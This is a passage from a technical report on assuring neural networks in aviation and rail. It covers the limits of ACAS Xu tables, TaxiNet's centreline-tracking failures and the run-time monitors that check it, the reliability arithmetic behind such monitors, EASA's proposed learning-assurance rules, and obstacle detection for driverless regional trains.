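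The guarantee does not cover sensor errors. If the measured bearing is wrong, the Safety Net returns the correct advisory for that measurement, which may be wrong for the actual encounter. The failed 2019 proof with 5% position error indicates how serious this might be. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn depending on the error, and might have kept alternating between them until the aircraft collided.

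The table itself can also be wrong, because it is the best solution to a model whose probabilities and rewards were chosen by people. The open-source systems, for instance, model an aircraft as accelerating or turning at the average rate half the time and at each extreme a quarter of the time. The rewards weigh the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an alert, so the best policy may accept a small risk. To make the horizontal system more robust, Julian and Kochenderfer changed this balance and calculated a new table. A Safety Net built on the old table would have reproduced its weaknesses exactly.

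In the DLR study's horizontal system, for example, both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and equal speeds were among the conditions in which the 2019 method could not prove that the aircraft stay apart. The method may have failed because it is conservative. Still, Christensen and colleagues did not analyse the closed loop, so their result shows that the system follows its table, but not whether the table avoids collisions. The backward search might help answer that question. Bak and Tran point out that a system with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so whole encounters can be checked whatever kind of network the system uses.

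The largest open problem is scale. The open-source systems leave out most of what the standards require. The horizontal system uses a single speed for each aircraft, while ACAS Xu must handle 0 to 600 knots. The vertical system covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the design maximum is 10,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range at a similar density would take about 1.2 billion grid points in each part of the horizontal system, more than 20,000 times the current number, and 130 million in each part of the vertical system, about 30 times the current number. They warn against reading their memory figures as estimates for a certified ACAS X.

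As a rough estimate, suppose that the full horizontal system kept its 40 parts and that the networks still disagreed with the table at only 0.35% of the points, despite having a far more complicated table to learn. The list would then contain 168 million exceptions, which would take about 2.2 GB in the proposed compact format of 13 bytes each. The plain list of best advisories would take 48 GB at one byte per point, so the network would finally achieve real compression at full scale, but the result would still be more than four times what a computer with 512 MB can hold.

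## Cameras that guide aircraft on and to the runway: monitors and fallbacks

Engineers could compare the ACAS Xu networks with a table of correct answers, but no such table exists for camera images because nobody can list every picture a camera might take of a runway, in every light and weather, with the correct output for each. Engineers who want to use a network for this task often add simpler equipment that checks its output and takes over when something looks wrong, rather than proving the network itself correct.

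A much-studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for following the painted centreline of a runway or taxiway. It uses a single camera image to estimate how many metres the aircraft is left or right of the line and the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. The aircraft moves, and the process repeats with a new image.

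### TaxiNet without protection

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers varied the starting position, heading, clouds, rain and time of day, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds per run. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the line, it had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway.

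When the researchers fed the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, it succeeded in all the runs that had failed before, so the network's errors had caused every failure. Some failures had obvious causes, such as dim light in the early morning, or a second runway that crosses the first at about 1,450 metres and interrupts its markings. The results also fluctuated strongly on cloudless afternoons, although the pictures were bright and clear. The aircraft's own shadow becomes visible to the camera shortly after noon, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

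Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82%. A version trained with many extra images of the crossing reached 86% and left the runway in 0.5% of runs, but it did worse on the rest of the runway. Another attempt, which added images of the crossing to the existing training set, lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

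### The architecture around the network

The software standard DO-178C also requires evidence that a program does nothing beyond its requirements, and nobody can give that evidence for a neural network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, therefore accepts that the network may behave unexpectedly and describes a system that limits the effect on the aircraft. His team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace built the system for TaxiNet's task, following ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify.

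The network steers as long as the monitors find no problem. Three of them estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the sideways speed measured by satellite navigation. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and serves as a reserve when the other two are unavailable.

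A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then compares the aircraft's current position, and the position where it would stop, with the permitted limits and commands normal speed, slow or halt. Braking is the fallback, and standing still is the safe state. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed. Cofer's team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the software meets them.

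To test the system, the team used badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, had to guide the aircraft at 4 pm, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to do so at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace published videos of the demonstration, which ran on a Boeing test platform. The videos show that the parts work together, but Cofer does not report the number of runs, missed errors or unnecessary stops, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

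### What each check can detect

An ODD monitor checks the conditions around the aircraft. Torens and Gupta describe in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* how DLR develops such monitors for vision-based landing. Designers list the permitted conditions, for example a range of altitudes, no fog, and daylight between 10 am and 2 pm. During flight, the monitor compares measurements with this list, so it cannot detect a problem that nobody listed. TaxiNet's shadow appears shortly after noon, within those permitted hours, and neither a clock nor a weather sensor detects a crossing runway.

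Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operation instead of a list written by experts. Around each recorded condition *i*, such as a combination of speed, altitude and weather, they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(*x*). It equals 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 further away. They combine these functions into

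α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) (1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α_N(*x*)),

which is close to 1 if at least one recorded condition is close to *x*. A condition is inside the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on separate data so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of permitted conditions. The method can capture combinations that experts would overlook, but only of quantities that someone has measured. The researchers avoided neural networks for this check, because a learned detector would need its own training, its own assurance and even its own ODD.

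Other monitors examine the image itself. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos evaluated detectors of unfamiliar inputs on airport images and other data. One type uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The reconstruction is usually good for images like those in the training data and poor for others. The monitor calculates what share of familiar images had a reconstruction error at least as large as the new image's, and it raises an alarm if that share is very small. Some of these alarms can be unnecessary, because an unfamiliar image may still be easy for the guidance network. Fremont and colleagues, for example, had added tyre marks to the simulated runway but dropped them because they barely affected TaxiNet, so an alarm about them would have been unnecessary. A network like TaxiNet can also misjudge an image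 that closely resembles its training data, and this kind of monitor would then not raise an alarm.

Comparing sensors can catch such an error. GPS does not depend on light, so it can reveal that a shadow has shifted the network's estimate. However, position estimates made by adding up successive measurements drift. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position is wrong by half a metre after ten seconds and by 4.5 metres after thirty. The vision monitor doesn't drift, but it depends on the same paint and light as the network. Cofer's design uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and either the vision or the GPS estimate to start the inertial one. A false centreline could therefore enter all three monitors, which would be a common-cause failure.

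Disagreement between sensors also doesn't show which one is right. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its radar and lidar had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and never established where she was heading.

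Finally, a monitor can test whether an output is physically plausible. An aircraft that taxis at 10 metres per second and points 5 degrees away from the line moves sideways at less than one metre per second, so an estimate that jumps by three metres between two frames must be wrong. The test would miss a constant error of three metres, such as one that a shadow could cause if it hardly moves during a half-minute run.

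### How reliable the protection has to be

Suppose that a learned component makes a dangerous error 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours, and that the whole system may fail dangerously no more than 10⁻⁷ times an hour. Let *q* be the probability that the monitor and fallback do not prevent harm after such an error. Then

10⁻³ × *q* ≤ 10⁻⁷, and therefore *q* ≤ 10⁻⁴.

Together, the monitor and fallback may let through at most one error in 10,000. If the designers divide this allowance equally, the monitor may miss one dangerous error in 20,000, and the fallback may fail in one of 20,000 activations. For catastrophic failures, where the target is 10⁻⁹, the combined limit would be one in a million.

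The probability *q* is the monitor's chance of failing when the network is wrong, not its chance of failing on an average flight. If 1% of the network's dangerous errors happen in fog that also makes the monitor fail, *q* is at least 1%, and the system fails at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, however well the monitor works in clear air.

Adding a monitor does not by itself make testing easier. By the 3/*n* rule, to demonstrate a *q* below 10⁻⁴, the monitor must catch 30,000 dangerous errors without missing one. If the network makes one such error every 1,000 hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours, as long as directly demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the whole system. The architecture saves effort only if engineers can verify the monitor by conventional analysis or provoke errors artificially, as Cofer's team did. If they provoke errors, they must also show that these resemble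 natural ones.

False alarms also cause problems. If a monitor wrongly excludes 1% of permitted conditions and checks once a second, it raises 36 false alarms an hour on average. An aircraft that keeps stopping on a runway blocks it for others, which is why Cofer's system first slows the aircraft and gives the estimates time to improve. Unnecessary activations can exceed the safety target even if the network makes no errors. Suppose a false alarm triggers emergency braking once in ten hours, and the braking itself causes harm in one of 20,000 activations. That adds up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ harmful events an hour, 50 times the permitted rate.

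Making a monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act. The aircraft in the earlier example is moving at 10 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees off the line. If detection and switching take 1.5 seconds and the aircraft then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 40 metres before it stops and drifts 3.5 metres sideways. On a taxiway that allows 8 metres to each side, the monitor has to react before the aircraft is 4.5 metres off the line. At half the speed, the drift is 1.2 metres.

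### From perception errors to a probability of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how often TaxiNet's errors add up to an accident. They did not model the camera or the 24 layers of TaxiNet. They replaced both with measured error probabilities, in four steps:

1. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and its heading into three (straight, left and right). A position more than 8 metres off the line or a heading more than 35 degrees off counts as a failure.
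2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it put each true class into each estimated class. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix.
3. They converted the counts into probabilities. Of 7,035 images with a straight heading, for example, TaxiNet classified 67.5% as straight, 30.4% as left and 2.1% as right.
4. They combined these probabilities with the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability of reaching a failure within a given number of steps.

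A short calculation with the published probabilities shows how this works. It assumes that the aircraft moves to the right in the same way as to the left. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The controller correctly orders it to continue straight in only 61% of cases. In 27% it orders a right turn, which takes the aircraft to the right of the line and points it further right. It should now turn left, but with a probability of 20% the estimates make the controller order it straight ahead, to the far right. There, the probability of the same mistake is 17%, and this time the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of all three errors in a row is

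0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9%. The corresponding path to the left adds less than 0.01%, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading in 95.7% of cases and a right heading in only 51.6%. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position is the reason.

The researchers also added a run-time monitor. They extracted patterns in TaxiNet's internal values that often accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of failed checks. About 82.1% of the images passed. The three-step calculation gives 0.4% instead of 0.9% when it uses the error probabilities for these images.

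That is a useful improvement, but the monitor still misses far more than one error in 10,000. TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong class for 3,333 of the images, and the monitor accepted 2,190 of these, about two thirds. It also rejected 840 images whose heading was in the right class, though the position estimate may have been wrong in some of them. Most of the missed errors would be harmless in practice, but the counts give no reason to expect that the monitor catches nearly all the dangerous ones.

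The calculated probabilities are also valid only if the test images represent the images in service and the mix of conditions does not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much light matters by listing TaxiNet's results separately for bright and dark scenes. For an aircraft on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and assigned 44 to one particular wrong heading. In the dark, it classified 499 images correctly and made that error for 621.

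The Markov chain also assumes that errors in successive steps are independent, given the aircraft's position and heading. The nine-frame calculation for obstacle detection looked so good because it made the same assumption. But a shadow or a dark evening lasts for the whole run, so one wrong turn makes another more likely than the chain predicts. The monitor has the same problem. If its checks were independent, five would fail in a row only once in about 5,400 attempts (0.179⁵), but five pictures taken in quick succession may all show the same shadow.

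The chain also gives a probability of zero to errors that never occurred in the test. TaxiNet, for example, never mistook the left side of the taxiway for the right in the 398 images from the far left, but by the 3/*n* rule the probability of this error could still be as high as 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for limited data, but they ignored transitions they had not observed. The intervals were also slow to compute: the program for them could not get beyond four steps in two hours, whereas PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. Because the chain counts steps, not hours, converting its results into a failure rate per hour requires further information.

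### Guarding the component or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that designers should trust learned components as little as possible. A system that has run for *n* hours without failure has only about an even chance of surviving another *n* hours, if nothing else is known about it. Engineers can make longer predictions for conventional systems because they understand how these work. If their analysis makes them 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction for about another 10*n*. They can then put a few systems into service and extend the prediction as experience accumulates. Training a neural network does not give them that understanding, so they have no basis for the initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want conventional guards to ensure safety, and treat any reliability the network has as a bonus.

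Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, try to assure the learned component itself. European regulators also pursue this goal, which they call learning assurance. The study was done for the FAA but does not represent FAA policy. The scenario is an aircraft that lands itself, for example because the pilot is incapacitated. After touchdown, three cameras on the nose and wings each supply a separate network, and the flight management system combines the outputs to steer along the centreline. The safety argument has to show that the specification captures what the aircraft needs, that the component meets it, and that nothing else in the component causes unacceptable harm. The researchers trace aircraft-level hazards to failures of the network, such as errors caused by slight distortions or unfamiliar images,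 and derive requirements from each.

They used a small network and simulated images taken in four conditions. Its makers had trained one version for each condition and one on all the images. The following values are squared errors, added up over the position and heading estimates, so lower is better:

| Training images | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
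| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all conditions helps a great deal, but the error at night is still four to six times as large as in the other conditions. If the three networks share the same training, they share this weakness, and a majority vote among them will not correct it. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their list of failure conditions is incomplete and that the method needs further work.

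The strongest objection to direct assurance is that it rests on premises nobody can yet prove. Engineers can prove properties of a network this small, as they did for ACAS Xu, but they would first have to define mathematically which images show a runway from two metres to the left, in any weather. Without that definition, they can only prove how the network responds to small changes in known images. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, offer a statistical substitute. They estimate a component's dependability and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the result can support a regulator's decision or trigger a fallback in operation. The estimate still depends on data, so it cannot establish very low failure rates without other evidence.

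The best objection to Bloomfield and Rushby, which they largely concede, is that a guard needs information about the aircraft's position and surroundings. If it gets this information from learned perception, the guard itself needs assurance. If it does not, its interventions may be so crude or frequent that operators reject it. Adding sensors or differently trained networks does not solve the problem, because no feasible test can show that they fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby propose choosing tasks that a simple guard can supervise. For example, an unmanned aircraft that has to stay within a fixed block of airspace needs only conventional navigation to detect a violation.

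The argument for a conventional guard is stronger when an aircraft taxis along a surveyed centreline, because GPS can measure its position without a camera and the aircraft can usually stop. GPS cannot detect a vehicle on the taxiway, though. For the landing in their study, however, Paul and colleagues classify the loss of all steering data just after touchdown as catastrophic, just like wrong data. A monitor that rejected all three networks at that moment would therefore cause a catastrophic failure, unless the aircraft had another way to find the centreline.

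## Europe's rules for learned components in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, wants developers to assure the learned component itself and is writing rules for how to do this. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for what EASA calls AI trustworthiness, which covers the evidence about the component, the role of its users, and ethics.

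EASA (2026) grades AI systems on four levels by how they share work with people. A Level 0 system processes information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person who gathers information or decides, as an adviser that suggests a cruising altitude would. A Level 2 system decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it, as a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway under a pilot's supervision would. A Level 3 system works with little or no human intervention in real time. NPA 2025-07 addresses assistance and human-AI teaming (Levels 1 and 2) and covers data-driven systems, as Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*. Level 3 appears only in a draft guidance paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

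The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, which is meant to incorporate the general specifications into the rules for particular fields. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for this work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, on subjects from airworthiness and air traffic control to ground handling.

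### The role of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, prompted the proposal. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, control of data, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no failure rate.

That list applies to aircraft manufacturers only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the list into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components. In NPA 2025-07, EASA tries to turn the list into specifications that aircraft engineers can use. It expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety.

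The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council of the EU had approved the Omnibus, a law to simplify the Act. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Aircraft makers will meet the requirements through EASA's rules, so the date of those rules matters more to them than either deadline.

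Safety components of critical infrastructure fall under the earlier date. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory recitals interpret the term narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Water pressure monitoring is one example. On that reading, a learned alarm for an overheating transformer would probably count, while software that plans the normal flow of electricity might not. Developers of these components assess their own compliance, whereas an aircraft needs a regulator's approval.

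### Why software assurance does not fit

Under standards such as DO-178C, a reviewer should be able to trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. For example, a line that triggers a warning below 500 feet traces to a requirement for that warning. A trained network's code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, with no lines that serve specific requirements in this way. Its behaviour depends on thousands of weights, which are numbers adjusted in training. If one weight is 0.83, the only explanation is that the training data and procedure produced that value.

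Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that this also makes a standard check on testing uninformative. Engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed. In conventional software, a branch that no test has reached points to a missing test or to code that no requirement calls for. In a neural network, every input passes through all the neurons, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Coverage therefore doesn't indicate how the network will handle other inputs.

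EASA addresses learned components through learning assurance. Its definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, requires planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", cope with new inputs (generalisation) and withstand disturbances (robustness).

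DO-178C aims for the absence of errors, whereas learning assurance lets a developer state how often, or by how much, the component may be wrong. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft industry standard, calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Operational safety then depends on the aircraft's conventional safety assessment, which must show that the system can tolerate the errors the component's specification permits.

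### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the right side, checking each stage against the requirements opposite it. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In the draft standard's version, developers design, train and verify the model in the first V, then implement it on aircraft hardware and verify it again in the second.

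A real example is Recommended Cruise Level, a small network that Collins Aerospace developed to suggest efficient altitudes to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins took it to the US regulator, but the European process would also suit it. The numbers below are illustrative.

The developers first consider the consequences of bad advice. The pilot decides whether to follow a suggestion, so a wrong one wastes fuel but seldom endangers anyone, which justifies DAL D, the second-lowest integrity level. They might then require the altitude the network suggests to be within 300 feet of the slow algorithm's result. The ODD could cover aircraft weights from 50 to 75 tonnes, headwinds and tailwinds up to 150 knots, and a range of air temperatures. The display should show no suggestion outside the ODD. A few lines of conventional code can enforce this, because the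 aircraft already measures all these quantities.

The data must cover the whole ODD, including combinations that airline records rarely contain, such as a heavy aircraft in very warm air with a strong headwind. The developers must specify how complete and accurate the data should be, check that it meets those requirements, and keep the training, validation and test data separate. The slow algorithm supplies the correct answer for any input, which avoids most labelling mistakes of the kind found in ImageNet.

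Developers train the component on the ground and finish before it enters service. They record the data, settings and software behind each version so that they can trace an anomaly to its source. They then freeze the network and verify it on examples not used in training. They count errors and also test robustness. For instance, a one-degree error in a temperature reading should not change the suggestion by 4,000 feet. For such a small network, they might even prove robustness for all inputs, much as Katz and colleagues proved properties of ACAS Xu. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the evidence that regulators are still exploring.

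In the second V, programmers turn the frozen network into aircraft software under DO-178C. They check that the software still behaves like the trained network, then test it together with the display and the other systems. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it has to analyse which of this evidence to produce again.

The process scrutinizes training data the way code is already scrutinized. That may be enough to find most gaps for the altitude adviser, which has only a few numerical inputs. Gaps are harder to find when the input is a camera image. A requirement to include bright afternoon images in the data would not have revealed TaxiNet's difficulty with the aircraft's shadow unless someone had thought to check for shadows.

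### What a generalisation bound promises

EASA asks for quantified generalisation bounds in its objective LM-04. Such a bound is a calculated limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how far the component's error probability in service can exceed its measured error rate. It holds only if the examples are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the inputs in service.

The simplest version follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For one fixed network and *n* random examples, the chance that the measured error rate is too low by more than *g* is at most

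exp(−2*ng*²).

Training complicates this because it selects a network that does well on the training examples, partly by luck. The bound therefore has to hold for every network that training could have selected. If there are *M* of them, the chance that at least one looks too good by more than *g* is at most *M* times as large. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *g* gives

*g* = √((ln *M* + ln 20) / 2*n*).

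Each of the early ACAS Xu networks has about 13,300 adjustable numbers. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, *M*, the number of possible networks, is 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰, and ln *M* is about 295,000. With a million training examples, the gap is 38 percentage points. With 100,000 it is 121 points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Developers would need about 1.5 billion examples to reduce the gap to one point. This simple bound shows why theory alone gives little assurance, although researchers have tighter bounds that use properties of the particular trained network.

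A separate test set works much better because the network is fixed before anyone uses the test set. *M* is then 1, and a million test examples give a gap of 0.12 percentage points. If the network makes no errors on them, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per answer. No bound based only on *n* independent examples can be substantially tighter.

If the altitude adviser gives one answer a minute and every wrong answer counts as a failure, then at 3 × 10⁻⁶ per answer it could still fail 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour. Regulators allow 10⁻⁵ per hour for failure conditions classified as major, which are associated with DAL C. To support that figure, the developers would need 18 million error-free tests, and for the catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹ they would need 180 billion. If the slow algorithm takes a tenth of a second per answer, 18 million answers take one processor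 three weeks, and 180 billion take a thousand processors about seven months. That is a lot of computing but conceivable, whereas testing a camera system on this scale is hopeless because every test needs a real picture and a checked label.

Even a tight bound describes an average over the operational design domain (ODD), which can hide a rare condition in which the network always fails. Developers can set separate limits for such conditions, but they then need enough test data for each one. If the inputs form a finite list, developers can avoid the problem by checking every entry, as in a Safety Net.

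EASA has looked for practical methods in its Machine Learning Application Approval research project. The final report (EASA, 2024) used aviation examples to assess tools for generalisation, representative data and robustness. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theoretical bounds with extensive testing. The calculation above suggests that this combination will rarely be enough for the highest integrity levels without a monitor or a proof.

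### From the trained model to the aircraft computer

All this evidence concerns the network on the developers' computers, and it no longer applies if the aircraft's version calculates something different. Rounding can cause such a difference even without a programming mistake, because it depends on the order of the operations. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

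A network adds up thousands of products, and different software may add them in a different order, which can change the result. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) list other causes of such differences in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. Aircraft software may store the weights as 8-bit integers, which can hold only values from −128 to 127. Some processors round once after a combined multiplication and addition, while others round after each step. Moving an intermediate result from the processor to memory can also change its last digits.

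These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is close to a limit or when two answers have almost the same score. If a detector scores "runway" at 2.001 and "no runway" at 2.000, a change of 0.002 can reverse the result.

Engineers could repeat every test on the aircraft computer, or they could reconstruct exactly how the training software performs each calculation. Valot and colleagues consider the second option very costly, and it works for only one version of software that changes regularly. They propose treating the difference as part of the permitted error. Let *f* be the correct answer, *f*₁ the trained network's answer and *f*₂ the aircraft version's. Then, over the same set of test inputs,

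max |*f* − *f*₂| ≤ max |*f* − *f*₁| + max |*f*₁ − *f*₂|.

If the altitude adviser is allowed an error of up to 300 feet and the trained network's largest test error is 260 feet, the aircraft version may differ from the trained one by up to 40 feet. If the trained network's largest test error is already 300 feet, the aircraft version has to reproduce it exactly.

To control this difference, the developers write an unambiguous description of the network between the two Vs. It can give only the mathematical formulas, or also fix the number format, the order of the operations, and finally the processor units and rounding rules. More detail brings the two versions closer together but takes more work. In industrial examples, Valot and colleagues found that networks could keep their verified properties even at reduced precision or on an embedded computer. However, their comparison uses a set of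 test inputs, so it does not by itself rule out a larger difference elsewhere in the ODD.

Special processors for neural networks add another translation step. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a new compiler for one such processor, written because the existing one transformed the network in too many ways for engineers to trace. The new compiler stores the result of each step for reviewers to inspect. The researchers ran LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on simulators of the processor. They designed the system with certification in mind, but the project has not yet produced a certified system.

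### The industry standard and the American approach

EASA intends to leave some methods to standards bodies. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and the American standards organisation SAE International has been preparing a common standard. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If both regulators accept it, it could do for learned components what DO-178C does for software.

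Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, the committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It gives June 2027 for the accompanying use cases, which are supposed to show developers how to apply the standard.

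The draft standard covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, provided the safety assessment assigns them DAL C or lower. This limit defines the standard's scope and does not mean that anyone has certified a range of products at DAL C. The altitude adviser, for which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreed route to approval, is DAL D.

EASA will similarly accept, at first, only learned components that are below DAL B and were trained offline on labelled examples. A developer cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is one part of a larger system. Until the new rules exist, EASA handles applications through special conditions based on its guidance papers.

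The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing procedures unless these are clearly inadequate, to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, and to keep the network fixed after approval. For new questions, the FAA and the applicant agree on the required evidence in an issue paper. Collins submitted the design of its altitude adviser, the ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements. Cofer works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant, and it does not include the network's accuracy.

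The FAA also objects that the draft standard mainly covers the development process and has too little on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the network's precision, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, the completeness of the data, and its behaviour inside and outside the ODD. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

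There is a good case for testing the finished network, because a carefully documented process can still produce a bad one. A sensible change can also make a network worse, as Fremont and colleagues found when they retrained TaxiNet with extra images of a crossing runway. But tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so both the FAA's list and the European process are needed. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that manufacturers may have to pay for both separately if the regulators do not agree on a common approach.

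Neither approach yet provides agreed guidance for DAL A or B. The runway alignment networks that Paul and colleagues studied would need DAL A, two levels above the draft standard's limit.

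## Driverless trains: building a safety case for obstacle detection

Trains seem easier to automate than aircraft because they follow a fixed path, signalling keeps them apart, and standing still is usually safe. Driverless metros have run for decades. On ordinary railway lines, however, someone has to watch the track for people, cars and fallen trees, and developers generally see no way to automate this without learned components. Railways have no equivalent of EASA's proposed rules for such components, so each developer has to build much of the safety argument from scratch.

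### Why open lines need obstacle detection

The standard IEC 62290-1 grades trains by how much staff still do. At grade of automation (GoA) 1, a driver controls the train and a protection system supervises it. At GoA 2, the train accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver watches the track. A GoA 3 train needs an attendant but no driver, and a GoA 4 train needs no staff on board.

Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß point out in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that existing driverless metros run only in closed, controlled surroundings. Secured tracks and platform screen doors keep people and objects away, so these trains can reach GoA 4 without obstacle detection. A regional train passes level crossings, woods and open platforms. Its signalling system keeps other trains out of the way but cannot detect a child or a landslide. Watching for such obstacles has always been the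 driver's job. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a report for the testing company TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) reports knowing of no system that fully takes over this task.

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, so it has to detect one from farther away than its own stopping distance. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, that distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a train needs 589 metres to stop from 120 km/h and 1,032 metres from 160 km/h. Slippery rails lengthen both distances. The German research project safe.trAIn, which developed an obstacle detector for a driverless regional train, required a detection range of 600 metres, according to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*.

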